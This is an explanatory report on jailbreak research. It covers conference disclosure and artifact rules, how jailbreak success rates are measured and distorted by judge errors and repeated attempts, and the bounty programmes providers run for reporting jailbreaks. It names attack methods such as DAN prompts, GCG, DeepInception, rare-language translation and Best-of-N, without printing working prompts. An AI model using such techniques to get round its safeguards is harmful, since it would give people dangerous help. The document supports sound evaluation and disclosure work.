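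| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | After final papers, due around 6 November 2026 | About 6 months |

The last date in the NeurIPS row comes from the NeurIPS calendar for papers on datasets and benchmarks.

The delays are longer if the first conference rejects the paper. If USENIX rejects it in the first round, the researchers can't resubmit it in the second, so they have to wait for the following year's symposium or try another conference.

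The study of "Do Anything Now" prompts by Shen and colleagues appeared as a preprint in August 2023 and as a conference paper about a year later. CISPA, the German research centre where most of the team worked, dates the conference paper to 7 August 2024. One paper isn't enough to establish a typical delay, but researchers who post a preprint on the day they submit it can expect to wait at least five or six months for publication, and considerably longer if a conference rejects the paper.

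By the time a paper is published, other researchers may have built on the preprint or found the same attack themselves. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS generally didn't let reviewers reject a paper for being too similar to work that had appeared online after 1 March, about two months before the deadline. Two teams that discover the same jailbreak in the same spring can therefore both publish, which is fair to the teams but adds to the near-duplicates that Rando complains about.

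### When the provider has to know

The clearest rule on disclosure is in the ethics guidelines for USENIX Security 2026:

> we expect researchers to disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they are discovered

Researchers can choose a different timetable if they have strong reasons, but they have to explain why the delay is better for users or the public. Reviewers may reject a paper if its authors told nobody about the flaw before submitting it and don't make a convincing case for waiting. The paper also has to name the organisations the researchers told and describe the outcome. If a flaw affects many organisations, the guidelines suggest going through a coordinator such as the US agency CISA.

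According to the guidelines, this rule is needed because somebody else may find the same flaw. A researcher who keeps quiet until publication may think nobody is at risk when an attacker is already using the technique. This reasoning applies especially to jailbreaks, since thousands of people are trying similar wording at the same time.

USENIX has since made the rule less prominent. The 2027 call doesn't repeat it, and only encourages researchers to consult the 2026 guidelines. The call says that disclosure during review is allowed, but not that it is expected. The ethics appendix, compulsory in 2026, is now optional, though strongly encouraged. Reviewers must still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject one on those grounds, so a team that told nobody would still risk rejection.

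NeurIPS has a shorter rule that requires authors to report any security vulnerability their paper reveals through whatever disclosure process the system's owner has set up. This leaves the timing to the provider and doesn't cover cases where the provider has no procedure or has one that excludes jailbreaks. The rule also leaves open whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability. DeepSeek, for example, told CERT/CC that the jailbreak in its report was not an architectural flaw.

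Slow publication can give providers more time to respond to an attack. A team that tells a provider about an attack on the day it submits to the first USENIX round gives the provider at least 142 days before the paper appears in the proceedings, compared with the 90 days Google Project Zero allows. If the provider needs longer, the researchers can ask USENIX for an embargo until the symposium opens, which extends the period to 351 days.

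The embargo covers only the conference's copy, so it gives the provider a long period before the attack becomes public only if the researchers don't post a preprint in the meantime. The rules allow them to post early, and they have good reasons to do so. A preprint establishes who found the attack first, and a PhD student may need something to show an employer before next August.

### What ethics reviewers look at

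Besides covering disclosure, the 2026 USENIX guidelines ask researchers to identify everyone the work might affect, including companies and the research team itself, and to explain why they did the research and why they decided to publish it. Citing a similar earlier study isn't enough to justify these decisions. The guidelines also state that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

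Several of the points apply to jailbreak research. Anyone who sends 100,000 harmful requests to a commercial chatbot is using the provider's computers and may be breaking its terms of service. The guidelines don't forbid this, but they ask researchers to consider the costs, reduce the scale where possible and decide whether breaking the terms is justified. They also ask how a team protected members who had to read disturbing material, a sensible question when students spend months checking whether a model's violent or hateful answers count as successful attacks.

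At NeurIPS, a paper gets a separate ethics review only if a reviewer or an area chair, who oversees the review of a group of papers, flags it, for example with a box marked "Safety and security". Ethics reviewers then comment and suggest ways to reduce the harm, but they can't reject the paper. The programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes such rejections as rare and says that the researchers received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

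This system saves effort on the many papers that raise no ethical problems, but it depends on somebody noticing the ones that do. A reviewer who knows optimisation well but knows little about security might not think to ask whether the provider has been told.

The rules also vary a lot between conferences. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 people in the field, including current and former organisers. Interviewees complained that the policies were complicated, differed between conferences and changed from year to year. For example, the ethics appendix was made optional for 2027, only two years after USENIX made an ethics section compulsory.

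For USENIX Security 2025, the first year an ethics section was compulsory, Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20% in the first round, mainly because papers lacked one. They presumably mean rejections on formal grounds, since a leading conference turns down far more than a fifth of its papers overall. Many researchers evidently hadn't read the instructions, but the figure doesn't measure how much harmful research the rule stopped, since a team could have behaved ethically and still left out the section.

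Some interviewees warned that stricter rules would lead people to do the minimum, for instance by having a language model write the ethics section. They may be right, but a disclosure rule is harder to satisfy that way, because a researcher who has to name the companies contacted and describe their replies must either contact them or lie. If the full appendix is too much of a burden, USENIX could keep only the disclosure requirement and lose very little.

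### Releasing the attack

Security researchers call the code, data and other materials behind a paper its artifacts. For a jailbreak paper, these might be the prompts, the program that generates them, the models' answers and the instructions for judging whether an attack succeeded. Other researchers need them to check the result, and an attacker could use some of them immediately.

USENIX generally requires researchers to release their artifacts. Every paper for 2027 must include an "Open Science" appendix in which the researchers list their artifacts and either give their location or explain why they can't provide them. Reviewers get access through anonymous links. Acceptance depends on the researchers releasing any artifact they can make public, and a separate committee checks that the final link works. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* warned that a paper could be rejected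 even after conditional acceptance if the researchers failed to share their materials.

There is an exception for "adversarial risk". The 2026 call described this exception more fully, as a way to keep attack methods from being misused before defences are in place. That year's USENIX call for artifacts gave zero-day exploits, which use flaws the vendor hasn't yet fixed, as an example of what researchers might withhold. Researchers were still expected to release everything else.

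The 2027 call asks researchers to give reviewers even the materials they won't make public, if they can. This works well for jailbreaks because a reviewer can confirm that the prompts exist and read the models' answers, while the public gets the success rates and perhaps the code for calculating them. When someone describes a jailbreak on X but withholds the prompt, nobody can make those checks. But several strangers also see a working attack, perhaps before the provider has blocked it, so the process depends on them to keep it confidential.

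NeurIPS encourages researchers to submit code but doesn't require it. It also says that models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards, such as asking users to agree to a code of conduct. The same approach could work for a collection of jailbreak prompts, though such an agreement is unlikely to stop someone who wants the prompts for fraud.

### How one paper changed

The first and final versions of the study by Shen and colleagues have the same main title but differ enough to mislead anyone who cites one while thinking of the other.

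| | First version, 2023 | Final version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts collected | 6,387 | 15,140 |
| Jailbreak prompts among them | 666 | 1,405 |
| Models tested | 5 | 6 |
| Samples in the question set | 46,800 | 107,250 |
| Where jailbreaks were moving | From public platforms to private ones | From online communities to prompt-sharing websites |
| Organisations notified | 4 | 5 |

Jailbreaks made up about the same share of the collection in both versions, 10.4% at first and 9.3% later. The number of models understates how much the tests grew. The final 107,250 samples came from asking each of 390 questions five times with each of 55 jailbreaks. If the team used the same questions and repetitions at first, the earlier 46,800 samples covered 24 jailbreaks, and the later success rates rest on a broader selection of prompts.

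The finding about platforms changed most. According to the preprint, jailbreaks were moving to private platforms, where providers would find them harder to detect, but according to the final version, they were moving to public websites such as FlowGPT. A provider that relied on the preprint might have focused on getting invitations to Discord servers just as more of the new prompts began to appear on public websites.

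Both findings may have been correct when the team wrote them. Websites became the main source only in September 2023, a month after the preprint came out. The test of OpenAI's November 2023 update must also have been added later, because the update didn't exist when the first version appeared.

The reviewers may have prompted these improvements by asking for more data or another model, but the team could also have decided to keep collecting prompts while the paper was under review. The new finding about websites follows from the extra months of data, whoever suggested gathering them. Outsiders would have to see the reviews to know whether the reviewers asked for the changes. NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion of each paper it accepts, so readers can often find out what the reviewers objected to and how the researchers replied. Papers that it rejects stay private unless their authors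 choose otherwise, so someone reading a preprint may not know that reviewers found a serious fault in it.

Even after review, the longer list of notified organisations leaves out Google, whose PaLM2 the team tested. The first version's five models and four notified organisations would match exactly if PaLM2 was added later. The team may have forgotten to update its disclosures when it added the model. A rule like the one USENIX had in 2026, which required researchers to say whom they had notified, gives reviewers a good chance of spotting such an omission, but someone still has to compare the organisations notified with the models tested.

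### What acceptance doesn't establish

A paper in the proceedings is more dependable than a preprint, all else being equal, because its text is fixed and citable and several specialists have had the chance to question its methods. But a reader who wants to know whether an attack works today may learn more from a preprint posted last week. When the "Do Anything Now" study was published, its average success rate for GPT-3.5 described a version that OpenAI had replaced at least nine months earlier. The researchers dealt with this well by testing the replacement too. Reviewers who can't ask for a major revision have to rely on researchers to run such tests on their own initiative.

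Acceptance also doesn't mean that anyone has repeated the attack. Neither conference requires reviewers to run the code. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material at NeurIPS or the optional appendices at USENIX either, though researchers often put the full prompts and the judge's instructions there. NeurIPS advises reviewers who want to run submitted code to use an isolated environment, because nobody has checked it for malicious software. A reviewer with several papers to assess in four weeks has little reason to go to that trouble, and would probably also have to pay for access to the commercial models.

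USENIX offers a further check in which a committee tests whether the artifacts work and reproduce the paper's results. It is voluntary and takes place after acceptance, so it cannot inform the reviewers' decision. It is also better suited to ordinary software than to commercial chatbots. A program rerun on the same data should give roughly the same results, but a provider may have updated its chatbot since the researchers tested it. If the same jailbreaks then succeed less often, that could mean that the provider has blocked the attack or that the original success rate was too high.

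## How far reported success rates can be trusted

An attack's success rate depends partly on which requests researchers test, how many tries they allow and who decides whether an answer counts as a success. Each of these choices can move the result by tens of percentage points, and papers don't always explain them.

### How researchers arrive at a rate

To measure a jailbreak, researchers need five things:

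1. A set of requests that the model should refuse. Many papers use AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues released in 2023.
2. A target model with known settings, such as its temperature, which controls how random its word choice is.
3. A number of attempts for each request.
4. A judge, meaning the person or, usually, the language model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack.
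5. A rule for turning the judge's decisions into one percentage, known as aggregation.

Suppose a team sends 50 requests ten times each, and the judge flags 60 of the 500 responses as successes, spread over 30 of the requests. The team could correctly report a success rate of 12%, counting responses, or 60%, counting requests that succeeded at least once. PrompTrend's 2.0% counted single attempts, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbreak papers generally count requests.

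The requests used to test jailbreaks may be poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about politics, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The models in the comparison had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak, but given requests like these, that doesn't necessarily mean the models were very unsafe.

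*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports similar problems in other sets of test questions. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb, so a jailbreak that works on bomb requests is counted as a success 24 times. The set that Shen and colleagues used for the "Do Anything Now" study includes a question about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms", without listing any.

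### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

A judge can miss a real success or flag a response that isn't one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. If *p* is the true success rate, then on average

observed rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Suppose a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts, and the judge flags 90% of real successes but also 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 responses, 50 are real successes, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 failures. The researchers therefore report a success rate of 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the responses they count as successes are failures.

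The same judge would report the correct rate for a jailbreak that works half the time, because its two kinds of mistake would cancel out. It would report 82% for one that works 90% of the time. An imperfect judge therefore tends to overstate how often weak attacks succeed and understate how often strong ones do.

These error rates are realistic. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), a preprint on jailbreaks that unfold over a long conversation, two PhD students labelled 300 conversations to check the judge. They estimated that it counted about 12% of failures as successes and missed about 15% of successes. The paper gives the expected error in the success rate as about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula above, the error is that small only when the true rate is between roughly 35% and 54%. If an attack never worked, the measured success rate would still be about 12%.

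A judge's errors can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time on both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured success rate is 60% for one model and 46% for the other. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures; on the second, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures. A paper that gives only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this problem. In a similar real case, two judges in an earlier study often mistook a harmless way that Claude 2.1 responded for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

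### How mistakes add up over many attempts

The calculation for an attacker who keeps trying works for a judge's mistakes too. If a team counts a request as broken when the judge flags any one of *k* responses, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

where *q* is the chance that the judge flags any single response, again assuming independent attempts. With a model that never complies, a judge with a 2% false positive rate will flag at least one of 100 responses about 87% of the time. The researchers would report a success rate of about 87% for an attack that never worked.

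On a set of 600 responses labelled by people, the combined judges used in *AI Security Leaderboard* wrongly marked 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. This is a good result, since few judges get below 2%, but at that rate 100 failed attempts per request would still produce at least one false success on about 90% of requests. The judges also missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. These misses matter more when the leaderboard reports that a model has no universal jailbreaks.

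Real mistakes aren't fully independent. A judge might repeatedly misgrade one kind of answer and never another, which would concentrate the false successes in a few requests and make the overall rate lower than the formula predicts. Even so, a judge that seems accurate on single responses needs a separate check before anyone uses it to pick the best of a hundred.

The formula also applies to screenshots on social media. Suppose 500 people each try a new jailbreak once, on a model it doesn't work on, and each has a 1% chance of getting an answer that looks like a success, such as a confident but invented recipe. The chance that at least one person gets such an answer is over 99%, and on average five will. If one of them posts a screenshot and most of the other people post nothing, readers may wrongly conclude that the jailbreak works, even if the person who posted it was completely honest.

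To correct for this, readers would have to know how many people tried the prompt, and on X or Discord usually nobody knows. A better test is whether the next person to use the prompt gets the same result. If the first answer was a one-in-a-hundred fluke, the next attempt will probably fail.

Single examples still have value. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof". One response that an expert has confirmed as dangerous shows that the model can produce it, even if nobody knows how often it does.

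### Jailbreaks that produce useless answers

The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count it as a success if none appear. This takes little compute, but it also counts gibberish, jokes and answers to a different question as successes.

One paper claimed that translating harmful questions into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and showed the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to build a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent and contained no usable information about explosives.

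They then compared several judges with people. They ran 17 jailbreaks on four models, one of which had no safety training, and paid five people to rate the responses. This gave them 1,361 responses scored from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1. On average, the list of refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 too high. Its ranking of the jailbreaks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), so a researcher who relied on it would have tended to pick the worse jailbreaks.

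StrongREJECT, a judge that Souly and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2024, gives refusals a score of zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are. Its average error was about 0.01. Another judge, HarmBench, did about as well, so by 2024 researchers had at least two much better options than a list of phrases.

They also found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, which is one reason for the useless answers. A prompt strange enough to get past a model's safety training can also make the model worse at answering the question.

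The problem hasn't gone away. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small, freely available models, using 50 AdvBench requests. They scored the results in three ways: with a list of refusal phrases, with a classifier trained on human preferences, and with a language model, Qwen3, that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. These are the averages over the three models for five of the attacks:

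| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive wording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first by two methods and last by the third. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. This supports Souly and colleagues' earlier finding with Scots Gaelic, one of the four languages in the new test.

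The figures in the third column may not be accurate, because nobody has checked Qwen3's accuracy as a judge in this setting. Qwen3 also wrote the persuasive prompts, which scored highest with it as the judge. That could be a coincidence, or Qwen3 might favour answers to its own prompts. The study is small, and the researchers didn't repeat the whole experiment to see how much the results vary, so it doesn't establish which attack is best. But a difference of 93 percentage points between two ways of scoring the same attack is too large to be due to chance.

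### Unfair comparisons between attacks

A researcher can also make an attack look better by giving it more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 paper that compared GCG with Generation Exploitation, a method that uses no special prompt and instead repeats the request under different model settings. The paper reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, but it scored Generation Exploitation on the best of 392 responses to each request and GCG on only one response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

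The 2023 paper claimed that some settings made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Most of the apparent gain came from counting the best of many responses.

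They then asked Llama 2 the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. A jailbreak paper that allows 50 attempts should therefore also report the success rate for making the plain request 50 times.

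The 83% may be inflated. A judge with a 2% false positive rate would wrongly count at least one of 50 failures as a success about 64% of the time, and many of the requests weren't harmful. The two teams also used different judges. Still, the jailbreak results had the same weaknesses, so the plain question is a fair baseline for them.

Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the test rules could reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the model Vicuna, repeated rewriting had a 64% success rate with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception had 32% with one. When they limited both to five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. They also cut the rewriting attack from up to five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

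The researchers also asked Llama 2 all 50 plain requests 100 times each. On a single try, it refused every request according to all three scoring methods. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100% by the list of refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated the rate at about 42%, which suggests that repeated attempts produced real failures too. A provider that tests each dangerous request only once could easily miss these failures.

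### How accurate the judges are

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) give the harshest assessment in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four freely available models, using 100 requests from the HarmBench collection. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. They used a version of the StrongREJECT judge to select apparently successful responses, and people rated 6,642 of these for how far the model had complied.

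By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the responses harmful, or about 22%, so the judge was wrong about nearly four out of five of the successes they checked. (The paper reverses the percentages, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.)

Schwinn and colleagues tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they were often all wrong about the same responses.

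These errors favour some attacks over others. A rough correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right). In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest rate before this correction and the lowest after it. It generates so many responses that the judge will wrongly flag some even if none is harmful.

The "coin flip" describes a judge's performance only on difficult cases. People rated only responses that one judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But reported success rates are based on the flagged responses, so errors in judging them still matter. Malicious code that didn't run could still count as harmful because the ratings measured compliance, so even the corrected rates may overstate the danger.

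Mu (2026) found much better results in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, which tested six judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. The best judge, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the responses in one set and 95.2% in the other, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. The JADES team had built the first set, which might have given JADES an advantage there, but JADES also came first on the second. Other judges did noticeably worse. In the set that contained no refusals, only 64.7% of the responses flagged by JailbreakBench's judge were real successes.

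The two studies' results could both be right, because real successes may be much rarer in one setting than in the other. In the second of Mu's sets, 22% of the responses were real successes. In an attack that makes thousands of attempts, the share might be 1% or less. At 1%, if a judge caught 90% of successes and wrongly flagged 3.9% of failures, only about 19% of the responses it flagged would be real successes. The same judge could therefore do well in Mu's test and badly on Best-of-N.

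Some judges make the opposite mistake and miss attacks that succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges on 596 labelled responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the real successes, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. A team using the worst of these judges would report that almost none of its attacks had worked.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed on whether a response was harmful only 76% of the time. Each agreed with the automated judge slightly more often, at 82% and 81%. This may mean that the judge is good, or that the boundary between harmful and harmless was too unclear for anyone to apply consistently.

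Some high success rates hold up when people check the responses. For *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), five people read two OpenAI models' responses to an attack. A majority judged the attack successful in 88% of responses from o1-mini and 84% from o3-mini, only slightly below the automated judge's figures. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses a correction similar to Schwinn's. The correction lowered the success rates, especially on a model with a stronger defence, but the attack still clearly beat the method it was based on.

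### Thirty attacks rebuilt

Reproducing published attacks helps show whether their reported success rates are mostly careless or invented. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce 30 of them. They used AI agents to read each paper, write a working version of the attack and check the code against the paper's description. They then ran each attack on the same model and requests as the original, with the same judge where they could. A typical attack took 25 minutes to rebuild, and the average was 28.

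On average, the new success rates were only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but some larger differences cancelled out in that average. The new rates ranged from 16 points below the published ones to 20 points above, and the typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points. This is still a good result for attacks that involve so much randomness, and it is strong evidence against the idea that researchers make up their numbers.

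The method slightly favors higher rates, though. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the published rate, a second AI agent looked for errors and tried to repair it, but attacks that scored too high weren't checked this way. Six attacks went through this repair. Without it, the rebuilt attacks would probably have averaged one or two points below the published rates, which is still close.

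Fang and colleagues tried to rebuild five published attacks, first from the paper alone and then with the original researchers' code as a guide. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with a published average of 77.0%. Most of the attacks depend on small choices about wording and retries that the papers leave out, which is a good argument for releasing the code, at least to reviewers.

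When a rebuilt attack matches the reported success rate, the procedure is repeatable, but it may still not measure harm. For example, if the original judge counted empty answers as successes, it will also count the empty answers that the rebuilt attack produces. Three of the original papers relied on human judges, whom Fang and colleagues replaced with GPT-4o.

Both studies tested DeepInception. Fang and colleagues closely reproduced its published success rate on GPT-4, measuring 42.0% against 41.6%, partly because they kept the same kind of judge. In Nguyen's tests on smaller models, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 66% depending on the judge.

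Even a completely accurate judgment of whether the model complied would not measure much of what people mean by harm. The answer might be wrong, or an attacker might find it just as easily elsewhere. Souly and colleagues chose requests that somebody with internet access could answer within an hour, so that publishing the results would be safe. A jailbreak could therefore get full marks on their test without giving an attacker any new information. Measuring what an attacker gains requires a different kind of test, closer to the ones that providers now use to score severity.

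### A checklist for any claim

These questions apply to claims made in a screenshot, an advert on a hacking forum, a security advisory or a peer-reviewed paper, though few will come with enough information to answer them all.

1. Is the claim that something *can* happen, or that it happens *often*? One confirmed example is enough for the first. The second needs a count of failures as well as successes.
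2. Which model was it, with which version, settings and date?
3. Would the model have answered anyway? Look for a test of the plain requests with the same number of attempts as the jailbreak.
4. How many attempts were there, and does the percentage count attempts or requests? If someone chose the example from many people's attempts, those count too.
5. Who or what decided that an attempt had succeeded? If it was a list of refusal phrases, the figure shows only how often the model didn't refuse in the expected words.
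6. How often does the judge make mistakes on this kind of response? Put its false positive rate into the second formula. If mistakes alone could produce the reported rate, the rate is no evidence that the attack works.
7. Did the same judge help to find the attack? If so, the attack may have learned to please the judge, and a different one should score the final results.
8. Has anyone else reproduced the result, and did they use a different judge? A seller's claim of 90% success with no second source is only advertising.
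9. Has someone who knows the subject read the full answer and confirmed that it would help an attacker? If nobody has, treat the claim as evidence that the model complied, and leave open whether the answer was dangerous.

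## Where a finding can be reported

Suppose a biologist with no ties to any AI company finds a universal jailbreak that gets chatbots from several companies to answer detailed questions about dangerous pathogens. She has counted how often it fails as well as how often it works, and she knows enough biology to see that the answers are right. She wants the companies to fix it, would like some credit, and doesn't want to end up in court. Her options for reporting it depend mainly on which company made the chatbot and on whether the answers concern biology or hacking.

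### Bounties by application

The best-paid route is a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set terms. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme covering its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards. It doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge. Researchers can apply at any time with their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

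Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) runs on HackerOne, a platform that manages bounties for many companies, and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The jailbreak has to produce detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions that only participants see. Anthropic gives participants free access to its latest model and classifiers for authorised testing, and it alone decides how much an answer is worth.

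Anthropic and OpenAI both now pay more than they used to. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 and raised that to $25,000 the following year. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got all ten questions answered from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team that managed it with several prompts. Applications were open for only three weeks and had closed by October.

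To be paid, the biologist would have to accept restrictions on sharing the finding. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that they take part, but they can't disclose any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use, share or publish participants' data indefinitely. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They also consider it legally unclear whether someone who has signed it may warn another company that the same jailbreak works on its model.

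### Open routes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI (2026) also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, which covers prompt injection against AI agents but not jailbreaks. To qualify, an attacker's text must make someone's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some real dangers, since an attacker whose injection works one time in five can send more emails.

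OpenAI may make an exception for other flaws that directly harm users and have a discrete fix. The biologist's jailbreak fits this exception poorly, because the people at risk probably aren't ChatGPT users and there may be no discrete fix.

Anthropic likewise excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty (rules dated 7 May 2026), but asks people to email them in with enough detail to replicate the problem. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) contains a similar invitation, with a different email address. The biologist could therefore write to Anthropic today without signing anything, though she might not get paid or receive a useful reply.

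Finders have a better option if their jailbreak is about hacking. After the events of June 2026, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit to it without an NDA, though Anthropic doesn't pay. Finders may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected providers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than biology ones because of outside pressure, not because they are less dangerous, and the timing supports them. But there is also a reason to treat the two subjects differently. In explaining Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic cites the security profession's long-held view that publishing software flaws responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders can patch a program after reading about its flaws, but nobody can protect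 people from a pathogen that quickly. This justifies keeping dangerous biology answers secret, but it doesn't explain why someone who reports a biology jailbreak needs to sign an indefinite NDA.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google started a dedicated reward programme for flaws in its AI products in October 2025, by which time it had already paid more than $430,000 for reports of such flaws. According to SecurityWeek, the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment issues, though Google still encourages people to report them. That summary may be too broad on prompt injection, since Google does accept some kinds of prompt attack.

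Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools inside Google's product. Users can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe or harmful, but they get no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. They can also file a legal complaint through a form, in which Google asks why the content is unlawful in their country and warns that it may take no action. Both tools are for reporting a single bad response, so the biologist would have nowhere to explain the method that produced it.

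The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared the companies' bounty programmes. Meta's bounties covered only privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks.

xAI, which makes the Grok models and now calls itself SpaceXAI, sends ordinary security flaws to HackerOne and asks for jailbreaks at a separate safety email address. In xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company promises to take every report seriously. Barton-Cooper tested that promise in October 2025, when he emailed details of a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

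This is one report, and only Barton-Cooper has described it publicly. xAI may have read it and fixed the problem without telling him, but he couldn't have distinguished that from being ignored, and he had no way to decide whether it was safe to publish.

### Going through a third party

CERT/CC is the best-established alternative. It takes reports about any company's systems, and it handled the jailbreaks found by Kuszmar and Liddle in 2025. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that CERT/CC's was one of only three that allowed anonymous reports. Its form has 13 required fields, while the form for OpenAI's public security bounty has four.

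The biologist could use CERT/CC to reach several providers at once, including Meta. She would get no money, and CERT/CC might decline the case. By default, it also discloses vulnerabilities publicly after 45 days, which would be uncomfortably soon for a biology jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix, though it can extend the period.

Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug bounty for generative AI, also accepts reports about any company's systems. The survey includes the AI Incident Database, which collects cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm. It is a good place to leave a public record, but not to post a working jailbreak that gets weapons information from a model.

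Reporting to a government is less straightforward. The US agency CISA has a form for security incidents, with 18 to 20 required fields, but by Longpre and colleagues' definition, a jailbreak that nobody has misused isn't yet an incident. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, required the state's emergency office to set up a way for the public to report "critical safety incidents", which are also mainly serious events that have already happened. Government bodies that test AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, aren't among the 12 systems in the survey. The biologist could write to one, but if she had already joined a bounty, she would first have to check whether her NDA allowed it.

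| Provider and route | Are jailbreaks in scope? | Who may submit | Payment | Confidentiality | Publishing or telling other providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, private biology bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000, less for partial results | NDA | Publishing needs consent; telling other providers is legally unclear |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | No, apart from possible exceptions | Anyone | Case by case for exceptions | Not set out in the launch announcement | Not set out in the launch announcement |
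| Anthropic, private biology bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA, even after a fix | Publishing needs consent; telling other providers is legally unclear |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks | Anyone | None | No NDA | Publishing allowed after agreeing the timing; finders may tell other providers |
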